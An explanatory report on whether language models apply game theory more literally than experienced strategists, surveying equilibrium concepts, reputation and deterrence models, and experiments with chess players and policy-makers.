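# Do language models apply formal game theory more literally than experienced human strategists?

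## What it means to apply game theory literally

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Economists use it to analyse auctions and wage bargaining, and strategists have used it since the early Cold War to think about deterrence and military crises. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that includes a good deal of this literature, from textbooks to worked exam answers. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) observes that people increasingly use these models for strategic decisions. This report asks whether a model that plays or advises in a negotiation, a standoff or a war game follows formal theory more literally than experienced diplomats, officers and security officials do.

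The answer matters because strategic advice always contains a forecast of somebody else, whether or not the adviser spells it out. Suppose a negotiator asks how low an offer the other side will accept. A model might work out what a perfectly rational counterpart would accept and present that figure as what this counterpart will accept. The answer would look rigorous and would probably be too low. More generally, the suspicion is that models lean too heavily on equilibrium reasoning and too lightly on caution, reputation and uncertainty. (Formal theory has its own models of reputation and uncertainty, so the complaint cannot simply be that the theory leaves them out.)

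### Games, best responses and equilibrium

In game theory, a game has players, a set of actions available to each player, and payoffs, which are numbers for how good each possible outcome is for each player. A strategy is a plan that specifies what a player will do in every situation where they might have to move. If everyone moves once and at the same time, a strategy is just a choice of action. A player's best response is the strategy with the highest expected payoff given what that player expects the others to do, so it may do poorly if those expectations are wrong.

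A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which nobody gains by changing only their own. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2010), in *Strategic Thinking*, recommend thinking of it as an equilibrium in beliefs, in which every player chooses rationally and has correct beliefs about the others. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, also separate these two conditions and point out that a person may choose rationally based on a mistaken belief. According to Crawford and colleagues, there are good grounds for expecting correct beliefs when players have long experience of closely analogous games, because learning tends to bring them to equilibrium. In a new game, players could reach equilibrium only by reasoning, and in many games the reasoning is too complicated for that to be plausible. A diplomatic crisis is usually a new game in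 this sense.

When a game unfolds in a sequence of moves, theorists use backward induction, solving it from the last move to the first. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or refuses, leaving both with nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, since something is better than nothing. The proposer, foreseeing this, offers the smallest amount possible. The result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium that remains one in every part of the game still left to play, so it never depends on a threat nobody would carry out. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) notes that real responders often turn down offers below roughly 30% of the money, so a proposer who followed backward induction would often get nothing.

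### The number-guessing game

A guessing contest most clearly shows the difference between solving a game and winning it. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins.

Suppose a player expects the others to pick at random. Their average will be about 50, so the best response is two thirds of 50, or 33 (ignoring the slight effect of the player's own guess on the average). But if everyone else reasons that far, they will all say 33, and the best response is 22. Further rounds lead to 15 and then 10, and after ten rounds in total the guess is below 1. Economists call this level-k reasoning. A level-0 player does not reason strategically, and a player at any higher level k best-responds to level k−1. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) gives the level-k guess as γᵏ × s₀, where s₀ is the average level-0 guess (here 50) and γ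 is the fraction in the rules (here two thirds).

The guesses shrink towards 0, and everyone guessing 0 is the only Nash equilibrium. No equilibrium can include a positive guess, because two thirds of the average would then be below the highest guess, and a player who made that guess would do better to lower it.

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran the two-thirds version with 67 people in four groups, for a prize of 20 German marks, about $13 at the time. The first-round average was 36.73, so the best choice was about 24.5. Nobody chose 0, the equilibrium. If one equilibrium player joined fifteen others averaging 37, the extra 0 would lower the overall average to about 35 and the target to about 23. Anyone who guessed between 0 and 46 would then be closer to the target than the equilibrium player.

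Experience moves players' guesses toward the equilibrium of 0, though less than one might expect. Nagel's groups played four rounds and saw the results after each. By the fourth round, the median guess had fallen to between 3 and 10, depending on the group, but 0 was not the best reply to the other players' guesses in any round.

Some people miss the equilibrium because they lose track of the arithmetic, but others work it out and deliberately guess higher. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) reports on contests in the *Financial Times*, the Spanish business daily *Expansión* and the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*. About 7,900 readers took part, and the winning numbers were 13, 16.99 and 14.7. The researchers took a random sample of 50 *Spektrum* readers who had explained their choices and described the whole chain of reasoning down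 to 0. Of these, 21 submitted a number between 0 and 1. The other 29 guessed higher because they doubted that everyone else would reason that far. Most of the 29 still guessed below 10, which was too low to win.

In this game, a small trial on real people helped more than further deduction. One entry came from a school mathematics class, which worked out that the numbers keep shrinking for ever and then argued about how many other entrants would notice. A pupil supposed that readers of such a magazine were quite sophisticated, and the class sent in 0.0228623. Another 21 readers reported that they had first tried the game on friends, relatives or pupils. About half of them chose a number between 12 and 17, the range that contained all three winning numbers, compared with 14% of all entrants.

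### Four meanings of "literal"

The maths class and the 29 cautious readers had the same theory but used it differently. This is one reason to separate the meanings of "literally", which can refer to at least four habits.

*Equilibrium play* means choosing the action that a Nash or subgame-perfect equilibrium prescribes, whatever real opponents tend to do. An example is guessing 0 against first-time players.

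The *rational-opponent assumption* is the belief that other players will reason and choose as a rational player would in theory. An adviser makes this assumption when assuring a client that the other side will accept 1% of the money because 1% is better than nothing. People make the same assumption about machines. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports an experiment in which subjects played a three-person guessing game against ChatGPT and Claude. The subjects expected the models to play rationally, but both models, in versions now long out of date, had chosen 50.

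*Textbook strategy* means acting on concepts from strategic theory as if they were instructions. One such concept is commitment, the idea that a player can gain by visibly giving up the freedom to back down. A model follows a textbook strategy if it recommends an irrevocable public ultimatum on the grounds that commitment confers an advantage, without addressing whether the rival will believe the ultimatum or has already issued one.

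Finally, a player may be *taking the stated game as complete*, considering only the payoffs and goals in the prompt and ignoring any that a real decision-maker would add. For example, such a player, if told to maximise territory, sacrifices a city's population for a strip of desert because the scoring rule doesn't count people.

A model can have one of these habits without the others, so evidence for one does not establish another. Someone who forecasts an average of 37 and guesses 25 is neither playing the equilibrium nor assuming rational opponents, but may well be taking the stated game as complete by treating the prize as all that counts. A model could also answer 0 without any view of its opponents. Teo argues that models solve famous games by retrieving and recombining solutions from their training text. If that is right, a 0 may be a remembered answer to a familiar puzzle and not evidence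 of what the model expects others to do. Or a model could expect rational opponents but miscalculate. Models can also use textbook strategy where there is no equilibrium to play. Many war games provide a scenario and a free choice of actions but no written payoffs, so a researcher can observe a model reasoning about commitment or deterrence but cannot say how far its move is from equilibrium.

### Why distance from equilibrium is not enough

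Equilibrium play is the easiest of the four to measure, because the researcher only has to compare the choice with the solution. The distance between the two doesn't measure how rational or how naive the player is.

In the earlier example, where the others average 37 and the target is about 25, guesses of 0 and 50 miss by the same amount. The player who guesses 0 has reasoned all the way to the equilibrium but misjudged the other players. The player who guesses 50 is farther from equilibrium and may not have reasoned at all. Teo similarly distinguishes a model that fails to find the textbook solution from one that finds it when people do not play it, and argues that better engineering can fix only the failure to find it.

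Whether an equilibrium choice shows that a player is applying theory literally depends as much on the game as on the player. When the number-guessing game has only two players, the lower number always wins, so 0 is a safe choice against anybody and a player needs no theory about the opponent to choose it. In some other games, ordinary people already play close to equilibrium. Camerer and colleagues describe a game in which players simultaneously decide whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. The number who enter is very near the number the market can hold, even when the players are new to the game, so a model that played the equilibrium there would be behaving as people do.

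A better measure is how much someone earns by following a piece of advice. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that a theory meant to guide action must do at least as well as people manage without it, and Camerer and colleagues turned this into a calculation. Using the recorded choices from an experiment, they work out what a newcomer would have earned by best-responding to a theory's forecast of those choices, then subtract what the subjects earned on average. They express the difference as a share of the largest possible gain, which is what somebody who knew the actual distribution of choices in advance would have gained.

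On five sets of experimental games, the Nash forecast captured 10, 39, 35, −4 and 3% of the possible gain. The researchers' own model, the cognitive hierarchy, captured 26, 71, 52, 35 and 17%. It is related to level-k reasoning, but each player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. The researchers fitted it each time on the other four sets, so it was always tested on games that hadn't been used to fit it. Equilibrium advice beat what people did unaided in four of the five sets, so following it is reasonable. But it captured less than half of the possible gain in every set, and in the fourth set people would have done better to ignore it.

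Resemblance to people is not a measure of good judgement either. The average guess in Nagel's first round was 37, which missed the target by 12. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes human-like behaviour, which includes similar errors and a similar spread of answers, from human-level performance, which means doing the task as well as people do. A model used to predict a rival has to account for how people err, but there is no reason for a model used to advise on the reply to make the same errors.

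### What a fair test needs

A comparison between models and experienced strategists should use the same game for both, with the same rules, information and wording, because small differences can change the results. The instructions in the *Financial Times* contest included an example in which 20 was the winning number, and guesses above 50 were much rarer there than in the other two newspapers' contests. Nagel and colleagues suspect that the example pointed readers towards low numbers. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* goes further and recommends testing people and machines on the same individual trials.

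If a language model's training data included the answer to a puzzle, the puzzle tests the model differently than it tests a student who has never seen it. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) describes one remedy, a version of the two-player guessing game that disguised the game but kept close to the original instructions. Because of the disguise, the wording no longer matches the original exactly.

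The people compared with a model should play the same game under the same rules and have relevant experience, because human play varies with background. By Nagel and colleagues' estimate, the share of players who reasoned all the way to equilibrium was zero among undergraduates in the laboratory, 27% among newspaper readers and 55% among economists and students of game theory. A model that looked very literal beside the undergraduates might look ordinary beside the theorists. The experiment with the disguised game used earlier results from 132 first-year students and 130 professionals with extensive knowledge of game theory. Those groups suit a guessing game, but a crisis game needs people who have handled real crises, because knowing the theory is different from having used or distrusted it under pressure.

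Many studies have no human group of their own. Teo lists comparisons between models and people in strategic games and finds that researchers often took the human data from earlier publications. Assuming what people would say is even less reliable. Ying and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems), where each question had a single official answer. On average, participants agreed with that answer only 69.7% of the time.

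The experimenter should also know how the opponents behave, since otherwise nobody can tell a good reply from a bad one. Zheng and colleagues met this requirement by using two simple programs as opponents in a version of rock-paper-scissors in which rock earns extra for beating scissors. In equilibrium, a player chooses paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter each. That mixture breaks even on points against any opponent, so it gains nothing from a predictable one. One program repeated its move after a win, and after a loss switched to the move that beats the one it had just played. The other repeated its move after a loss, and after a win switched to the move that its last one beats.

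People beat both programs, by an average of about 6 points against the one that repeated its winning moves and 25 against the one that repeated its losing moves. Six models from 2024 and early 2025 beat the first program by about 15 points but lost to the second by about 16. Players who stuck to the equilibrium would have done worse than the models against the first program and better against the second. Because both programs followed fixed, simple rules, the models' loss suggests that they failed to spot and exploit a pattern. Measuring only how far their play was from equilibrium would not have revealed this.

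A fair test also needs repeated runs, because the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In the disguised guessing game, each model played 25 independent rounds. Ying and colleagues add that models of whole populations should be compared with the full spread of human answers, since a group split evenly between 0 and 50 has the same mean as a group that unanimously says 25. Twenty-five runs of one model show how much a single adviser varies, not how much 25 officers or diplomats would differ, so a government that consults one model is much like one that consults the same person many times.

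## What formal theory says about reputation, uncertainty and caution

Formal game theory can account for reputation, uncertainty and caution. A language model that ignores what a rival will remember from the last crisis is therefore either using a simple version of the theory or using a better version with poor beliefs and payoffs. Anyone trying to correct the model needs to know which problem it has, because better intelligence about the rival won't help if the model has left out the harm a war would cause.

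### The chain store paradox

In the simplest version of the theory, a reputation for toughness can be worthless. *The chain store paradox* (Selten, 1978) describes a store with branches in twenty towns and one potential competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter the market, and everyone sees what happened in the earlier towns. *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) gives the payoffs. If a competitor stays out, it earns 1 and the store earns 5. If it enters, both earn 2 if the store shares the market and nothing if the store starts a price war.

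Backward induction starts in the twentieth town. There are no later competitors to deter, so a price war would cost the store 2 and gain it nothing. The store will share the market, and the competitor, knowing this, enters. In the nineteenth town the store might like to fight as a warning, but the twentieth competitor will enter anyway, so the warning would have no effect. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth town and every earlier one. All twenty competitors enter, the store never fights, and it earns 40.

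A store that ignored this argument might do better. In Trockel's example, it fights the first seven entrants. This deters the next nine competitors, and those nine towns alone bring in 45. Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox* presents the game as a case where even well-informed players are likely to depart from the backward induction result, and suggests that explaining human strategy requires a theory of limited rationality.

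Other economists kept the assumption that players are rational and looked for the one that made reputation worthless. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, traced the result to common knowledge: everyone knows that sharing the market is the store's best reply to entry, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Under that assumption, the twentieth competitor would still expect the store to share after watching it fight the other nineteen, because nothing the store did could count as evidence about it. This is the strongest form of the rational-opponent assumption, and a model's advice never to fight would be justified only if the assumption were certain to hold.

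### What a small doubt changes

In *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982), competitors are no longer certain that the store is ordinary. They think there is a small chance, p, that it is tough, meaning that it prefers a price war to sharing the market and always fights. An ordinary store loses by fighting but may want competitors to mistake it for a tough one. A competitor gets 0 for staying out, b for entering peacefully and b − 1 for entering and meeting a price war, where b is between 0 and 1.

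In the last town, an ordinary store has no future competitors to deter, so only a tough store fights. Entering is therefore worth b − p on average, and the competitor stays out if p is greater than b.

In earlier towns, an ordinary store sometimes bluffs. Let F be the overall chance that the store meets entry with a price war. A tough store always fights, so by Bayes' rule (the formula for updating a probability on new evidence), the chance that the store is tough after a fight is p/F. When n towns remain, including the current one, an ordinary store in equilibrium bluffs just often enough for a fight to raise that chance to bⁿ⁻¹, the level at which the next competitor is undecided. F therefore equals p/bⁿ⁻¹. If p is already above bⁿ⁻¹, the store always fights and F is 1. In both cases, the current competitor stays out if F is greater than b, which happens when p is greater than bⁿ.

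If b is one half, the doubt needed to keep a competitor out is a half in the last town, a quarter in the one before, then an eighth, a sixteenth and so on. Kreps and Wilson trace the game for an initial doubt of one in ten. If there were twenty towns, the first seventeen competitors would stay out. The eighteenth would enter, because one in ten is less than the eighth needed there, and would face a 40% chance of a price war. If the store then shared the market, everyone would know it was ordinary and the last two would enter as well. A doubt of one in a thousand is enough to keep competitors out as long as more than ten towns remain.

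Milgrom and Roberts reached a similar result by giving competitors a different doubt, which is that the store may be following a fixed rule, such as always fighting, whatever its payoffs. In their model, a reputation is worth more when the store has more markets to defend and gives more weight to future profits. They mention a possible real case, the "fighting ships" that shipping lines used against new competitors in the early twentieth century, but concede that it is hard to tell whether the lines were also trying to deter others.

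A similar doubt can sustain cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If they play a known number of rounds, backward induction implies that they defect in every round. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, supposed that one player sees a small chance that the other is playing tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the opponent's previous move. A calculating player then has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat, because departing from it would reveal the imitation and both would defect from then on. The maximum number of rounds in which anyone defects depends on the payoffs and the size of the doubt, but not on the length of the game.

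That ceiling can be high. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 1, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 1.5 while the victim loses 1. With a doubt of one in a hundred, the proof rules out defection only while more than about 700 rounds remain, and only in equilibria where neither player could do better without the other doing worse. Kreps and colleagues say that their bounds are loose, so cooperation may last much longer than they could prove. The kind of doubt also matters. If the only doubt is whether one of the players enjoys mutual cooperation, the players still defect throughout. If each player has that doubt about the other, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed.

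Laboratory evidence on reputation models is mixed. Andreoni and Miller tested the cooperation model directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it appeared to predict well. But Wilson's 1987 survey, *Deterrence in Oligopolistic Competition*, cites a market experiment by Isaac and Smith that found no predatory pricing under conditions where theory favours it.

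### Who chooses the doubt?

Kreps and Wilson saw that if a doubt of one in a thousand can reverse the result, their solution depends on which doubt the theorist chooses. They wrote that "nothing in the theory of games will help one to do this", and suspected that a clever choice could produce almost any outcome. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* later proved something close to this for doubts about the number of rounds. A very small departure from common knowledge of that number allows cooperation, and also nearly any other feasible outcome that gives each player at least what they could guarantee themselves.

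Trockel accepted that doubt is realistic but questioned whether the paradox was inevitable without it. He had the store choose its response before learning whether the competitor will enter. Fighting then becomes part of an equilibrium even among fully rational players with no doubts about payoffs. Trockel admits that this equilibrium is no more plausible than before if the game is played once. It becomes plausible over many towns, as competitors see the store carry out the response it chose.

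In a 1981 article, Rosenthal proposed dropping equilibrium and having players assign a probability to every later choice in the game, then work backwards from those probabilities as they would in a decision with no opponent. This simplifies the store's problem in Selten's game. A price war costs 2, and each additional competitor it deters is worth 3, so fighting pays if it deters more than two thirds of a competitor on average. The store still has to estimate how many it will deter, which is difficult. Kreps and Wilson objected that such estimates are ad hoc, but conceded that their own assumptions about what competitors know were also ad hoc.

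Two language models could both use backward induction correctly and still disagree about whether to fight, because one is certain about the store's type and the other isn't. An evaluator who sees only the recommendation couldn't tell a reasoning error from a difference in beliefs.

### Where caution enters a crisis calculation

The same is true of caution. Imagine a state in a standoff, where yielding is worth 0 and winning is worth 10. If neither side yields, the result is a disaster worth −100. Let p now be the chance that the rival will not yield. On average, standing firm is worth

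10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p

which is positive only if p is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. If disaster is worth −10,000, the calculation becomes 10 − 10,010p, and the limit falls to about 1 in 1,000. A state that was right to stand firm against a 5% risk should now yield. The method is exactly the same, and all of the extra caution comes from one number.

Reputation can instead favor standing firm. Suppose yielding is worth −5 instead of 0 because it would invite later challenges. If disaster is worth −100, standing firm is now the better choice as long as the risk of disaster is below 13.6%. Advice to "take reputation into account" may therefore make a model more aggressive. Kreps and Wilson found something similar when they gave both the store and a single repeated competitor a reputation to protect. The two fought a price war, each daring the other to give up, even when both were almost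 certain to lose money at first.

The calculation should also include uncertainty about the rival. Suppose an adviser sees a 90% chance that the rival is weak and a 10% chance that it is determined. A weak rival would resist 2% of the time, and a determined one 90% of the time. The overall chance of resistance is 10.8%, which is too high to justify standing firm when disaster means a loss of 100. An adviser who planned only for the most likely kind of rival would use 2% and stand firm. This mistake is easy to make in fluent prose, where "the rival will probably back down" can become "the rival will back down" unnoticed.

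Equilibrium analysis gives limited guidance here because it doesn't determine which side will yield. If the rival faces the same payoffs, the state stands firm and the rival yields in one equilibrium, and the roles are reversed in another. In a third, each side stands firm with a probability of 1 in 11, which leads to disaster in an average of 1 in 121 crises. An adviser who says that a rational rival will yield has picked the equilibrium that suits the client, and the rival's adviser can just as logically pick the opposite one.

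If a prompt gives values only for winning and yielding, and the model adds none for disaster, standing firm appears to carry no risk. The model is then treating the stated game as complete, and better reasoning about equilibria would not fix that.

Wilson notes that game theorists routinely account for behaviour that other disciplines might call irrational by assuming that players are risk-averse or have limited knowledge. This keeps the theory flexible, but it can be too convenient, since a theorist can explain any cautious decision afterwards by assuming a worse disaster. The theory is also hard to use in advising on an unprecedented crisis. If a risk is acceptable only below 1 in 1,000, an adviser must be able to tell a risk of 1 in 500 from one of 1 in 2,000, and nobody has the data to do that. A strategist may be cautious because they don't trust the estimate at all, and a model does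 not solve that problem by reporting its result to three decimal places.

### Commitment and the threat that leaves something to chance

So far the state has taken the rival's behaviour as given, but much of strategic theory is about changing it. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) treats most conflicts as bargaining, because even enemies usually share an interest in avoiding some outcomes. A threat can work only if the other side believes it. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a lecture from 1959, treats this as the threatener's central problem, because punishing a victim who resists may hurt the threatener too, which gives the victim reason to doubt that the punishment will come.

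One solution is commitment. If the state can visibly make it impossible for itself to yield, the rival gets 0 by yielding and −100 by refusing, so it yields. Schelling's examples include stretching a "trip wire" across an enemy's path of advance and staking national honour on carrying out the threat. The move fails if the rival doesn't notice it, and it is disastrous if the rival has already made the same commitment.

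Schelling set several other conditions for effective threats. A threat might not control an irrational opponent. It has to leave the opponent a tolerable way out and carry an implicit promise not to punish an opponent who complies. A threat of all-out retaliation can backfire, because an enemy who decides to defy it has a strong reason to begin with an all-out attack. Language models sometimes cite Schelling when they play simulated crises. If they take from his book only the idea that commitment is an advantage, they are applying his theory without many of its conditions.

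A state cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose, because carrying out the threat would be suicidal. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, explains Schelling's argument that a state can still credibly take steps that raise the risk of a nuclear war starting by accident or loss of control. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. In the resulting contest, known as brinkmanship, each side can quit or hold on a little longer, which raises the risk to both.

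Suppose that holding on for one more round carries a 2% chance of disaster unless the rival gives way, and that the state intends to yield after that round. Let q be the chance that the rival gives way. If winning is worth 10, yielding 0 and disaster −100, holding on is worth 10q − 2(1 − q), which is better than yielding if q is above one in six. If disaster is worth −10,000, q must be above 95%. Small steps let a state apply pressure without choosing catastrophe, but even a small step can carry a large expected loss if the disaster is bad enough.

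Powell defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike that it would run to prevail. Resolve rises with what the state would gain by winning and what it would lose by yielding, and falls as disaster gets worse, just as the limit does in the standoff. If both sides knew who was more resolute, the less resolute side would back down at the start and there would be no crisis. So in this theory crises happen only because of uncertainty. They don't require reckless leaders. Powell argues that states in the model may be very reluctant to go on but even more reluctant to back down, and that some scholars have misread brinkmanship as an eagerness to run risks. He finds this consistent with the historian Marc Trachtenberg's account of the Cuban missile crisis, in which American officials accepted some risk of nuclear war and deliberately used it to influence Soviet choices.

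Formal results can also contradict the usual slogans about showing resolve. Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, modelled a crisis in which neither state knows how resolute the other is. He found that the more resolute state may lose, and that greater resolve can make a state less likely to prevail. He also found that reducing misperception may destabilise a crisis, so giving the two sides more information about each other is not always safe. It may not be possible either, because, as Fey and Ramsay describe the wider literature on crisis bargaining, each side has private information that the other needs to find a settlement, and an incentive to misrepresent it.

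Careful calculation can lead to more dangerous behaviour, as in the case of missile defence. If a defence reduced the loss from a disaster in the standoff from 10,000 to 100, the state could rationally accept about ninety times the risk. Powell concludes that an American national missile defence, unless extremely effective, would probably raise the chance of nuclear weapons striking the United States, because the country would press its interests harder. This could happen without anyone overestimating the defence.

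### The dispute over rational deterrence

All of this assumes that leaders weigh gains, losses and probabilities roughly as the formal models describe. Schelling warned that results based on this assumption might turn out to be "either a good approximation of reality or a caricature". In a well-known exchange in 1989, political scientists argued about which of these described rational deterrence theory, which holds that a challenger will hold back if the threatened losses are credible and large enough to outweigh the expected gains.

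Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal, in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, defended the theory against historical studies that seemed to refute it. They objected mainly to how scholars had chosen the cases. If deterrence succeeds quietly ninety times and fails ten times, a historian who studies crises will find most of the failures and few of the successes, and may conclude that deterrence rarely works. Achen and Snidal also argued that the theory doesn't require leaders to do the calculations in their heads, only to act roughly as if they had.

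Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, in *Rational Deterrence Theory*, answered that the theory describes decision-makers who don't exist. In their case studies, leaders often challenged a deterrent threat because they felt driven to it, for example by political weakness at home, and then persuaded themselves that the challenge would succeed. Robert Jervis had argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders tend to fit new evidence to what they already believe, and to assume that others can see their peaceful intentions. A rival can then mistake a military build-up meant to deter for preparation for an attack, and its reaction seems to the leaders to confirm that it was hostile all along.

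Achen and Snidal have the better argument about how often deterrence works, because a collection of failures cannot give a failure rate. But apparent successes are hard to count too, since a country that didn't attack may never have wanted to. The assumption that people act "as if" they had calculated is also more plausible for a firm that sets prices every week than for a president in a first nuclear crisis, who has had no chance to learn from earlier mistakes. Lebow and Stein's evidence is more useful to an adviser, who has to judge what one particular leader will do and gets little help from a theory about the average challenger.

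Powell replies to the critics that rational deterrence theory explains failures too, since uncertainty about resolve can lead two rational states into a crisis. A failure of deterrence is therefore not in itself evidence that anyone was irrational. But a theory compatible with both success and failure predicts little until someone measures the states' beliefs and resolve independently. Wilson doubted that the positive findings from models of market competition would carry over to military affairs, but thought the models could refute sweeping claims and identify conditions under which deterrence fails even among perfectly rational players.

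Some of what Jervis describes fits easily into the formal models. For example, a leader who underestimates a rival's resolve has the wrong p. His point about how people handle evidence is harder to fit, because the reputation models assume that observers update their beliefs correctly. Kreps and Wilson show how much this matters with a two-town game. In one equilibrium, even a tough store shares the first market, because the second competitor would take a price war as a sign of weakness. This equilibrium meets their formal requirements, and they reject it only because the competitor's beliefs are not sensible. In a real crisis, a rival might well read a show of force as panic, and a language model advising the other side would need evidence about that rival to predict this.

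## How experienced human strategists behave

Judging whether language models apply game theory more literally than experienced strategists requires knowing how literally the strategists apply it. Many social scientists expected experience to bring people closer to formal theory, because practitioners learn from their mistakes and those who don't tend to lose their positions. People who suspect language models of being more literal assume the opposite, that experience teaches strategists to distrust the theory. Researchers have tested both ideas by having chess grandmasters, former members of Congress, sitting legislators and nuclear strategists play games.

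### Chess players and the centipede game

Two teams of economists gave chess players the same game and got opposite results on whether they use backward induction. Chess players should be especially likely to use it because they routinely work backwards from future positions, though they are not experienced strategists in the sense of having handled real negotiations or crises.

In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to stop and take the larger share of a pot of money or pass and let the pot grow. In the version that both teams used, the pot starts at $5 and doubles with every pass. If the first player stops immediately, they get $4 and the second player gets $1. If the first player passes and the second stops, the second gets $8 and the first gets $2. On the sixth and last turn, the second player can stop and take $128, or pass, which gives them $64 and the first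 player $256.

A second player who cares only about money will stop at the last turn. The first player, foreseeing this, will stop one turn earlier, and the same reasoning applies back to the first move. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, the players divide $5 when they could have divided $320.

Few ordinary players take the money at every opportunity. In an early experiment at Caltech, only one of 138 subjects did. Experience of the game doesn't necessarily bring players closer to the equilibrium. *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested a game in which the pot grew in equal steps and was split evenly if nobody stopped. In the first round, 30% of games ended at the first move, and in the second only 15% did. Players who departed from the equilibrium tended to care more about other people's payoffs in a separate task,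 but scores on a test of reflective thinking did not predict how people played.

Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, found that 69% of highly ranked chess players stopped the centipede game immediately. *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020), a teaching page on their data, lists 211 games from tournaments in Spain. All 26 grandmasters who moved first stopped immediately, as did 22 of the 29 International Masters, the next title down. Only 7.5% of the students in the same research did.

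Palacios-Huerta and Volij attributed the result to what chess players believe about each other. A player who is sure that the opponent can also reason backwards has no reason to pass. The working-paper version of *Field Centipedes* reports some laboratory evidence for this. The equilibrium outcome was ten times as common when students played against chess players as when they played among themselves. Many of the students adjusted their play because they had a different opponent, not because they had become better at logic.

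Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, then ran the game with 206 chess players at tournaments near Chicago and in Philadelphia. Only 3.9% of first players stopped on their first turn, and none of the 16 grandmasters who moved first did. Of the players who reached the last turn, 37% passed, giving up a guaranteed $64.

The same players also took part in "race to 100", a purer test of backward induction because one player gets the whole prize, so fairness and trust don't matter. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins. The second player can always win by bringing the total to 10, then 20, then 30 and so on. In 57% of the games, a player had found this solution by the time the total reached 10. Fifteen players made no mistakes in this game or in a harder variant. Between them, they had ten chances to stop the centipede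 game at the first move, and they passed every time. Levitt and colleagues concluded that passing is not a sign that someone can't reason backwards.

Passing was also profitable. First players who passed ended up with $44.85 on average, compared with the $4 they could have taken.

Passing can be the better choice even when the opponent will probably stop. Suppose the first player passes once and plans to stop at the third turn, when their share would be $16. They get $2 if the opponent stops first and $16 otherwise, so passing is better on average than taking $4 unless the chance that the opponent stops is more than six sevenths, or about 86%. Even the Spanish players may not have stopped that often. In the 11 games there in which an International Master or a Federation Master (a slightly lower title) passed at the first move, eight opponents stopped at the next turn. In the other three games,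 the first player took $16. Passing therefore earned an average of $5.82, though 11 games are far too few to support a firm conclusion.

It remains unresolved why the American and Spanish chess players behaved so differently in the centipede game. Levitt and colleagues suggest that tournament players are used to cooperating. The researchers had heard of players agreeing on draws in advance, or agreeing that the winner of a game would keep only 60% of the prize money. One grandmaster told them that he would have stopped against an enemy, but that this opponent was a friend he could trust. This explains the American result but not the Spanish one, unless players there had different customs. The American pairs also differed in playing all their games with the same partner, but the order of the games had no apparent effect on how they played the centipede game. Neither result supports the idea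 that experts play the equilibrium whatever the opponent, since the Spanish players' own explanation would depend on facing other experts.

The chess players' skill was also narrower than their titles suggest. When Levitt and colleagues let players add numbers from 1 to 10, the winning totals no longer ended in zero but became 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89. The logic was the same, but players solved only 12.6% of games at the first move, and nearly two thirds remained unsolved until the total reached 78 or more. If this change can keep grandmasters from seeing the solution, a diplomat's skill at trade talks may not carry over to a missile crisis.

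### Policy-makers in the ultimatum game

Bargaining experiments have recruited people more like those who might one day consult a language model. In *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining* (2014), LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues had 102 people with an average of 21 years' experience play the ultimatum game. Sixty-seven had worked at a high level in government, including former members of the House of Representatives and officials from the State Department and the Treasury. Most of the others were senior corporate strategists. A group of 132 college students played the same game.

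Each pair bargained over a $100 lottery prize. Each person made one offer as proposer and, as responder, named the smallest amount they would accept. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, both numbers are close to zero. Students offered $39 on average and demanded $25. The experienced group offered $43 and demanded $31, so both its figures were further from the equilibrium.

The experienced group were at least as good at strategic reasoning as the students. When the same people played six versions of the number-guessing game, the experienced group were 29 percentage points less likely than the students to guess in a way that looked random, and more likely to reason one or two steps ahead. In another task they were more willing to wait for a larger reward, which agreed with earlier work by Emilie Hafner-Burton and colleagues on the preferences of international decision-makers. Hafner-Burton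 also worked on the bargaining study, and she and others had argued that experienced elites should be better strategic reasoners than the usual student subjects.

The experienced group's higher demands are hard to explain by patience or deeper reasoning, because individuals in both groups who showed more of either tended to demand less. Each additional patient choice was associated with a demand about 57 cents lower. The experienced group made 3.4 more patient choices on average, so based on patience alone, their demands should have been about $2 lower than the other group's, but they were $6 higher.

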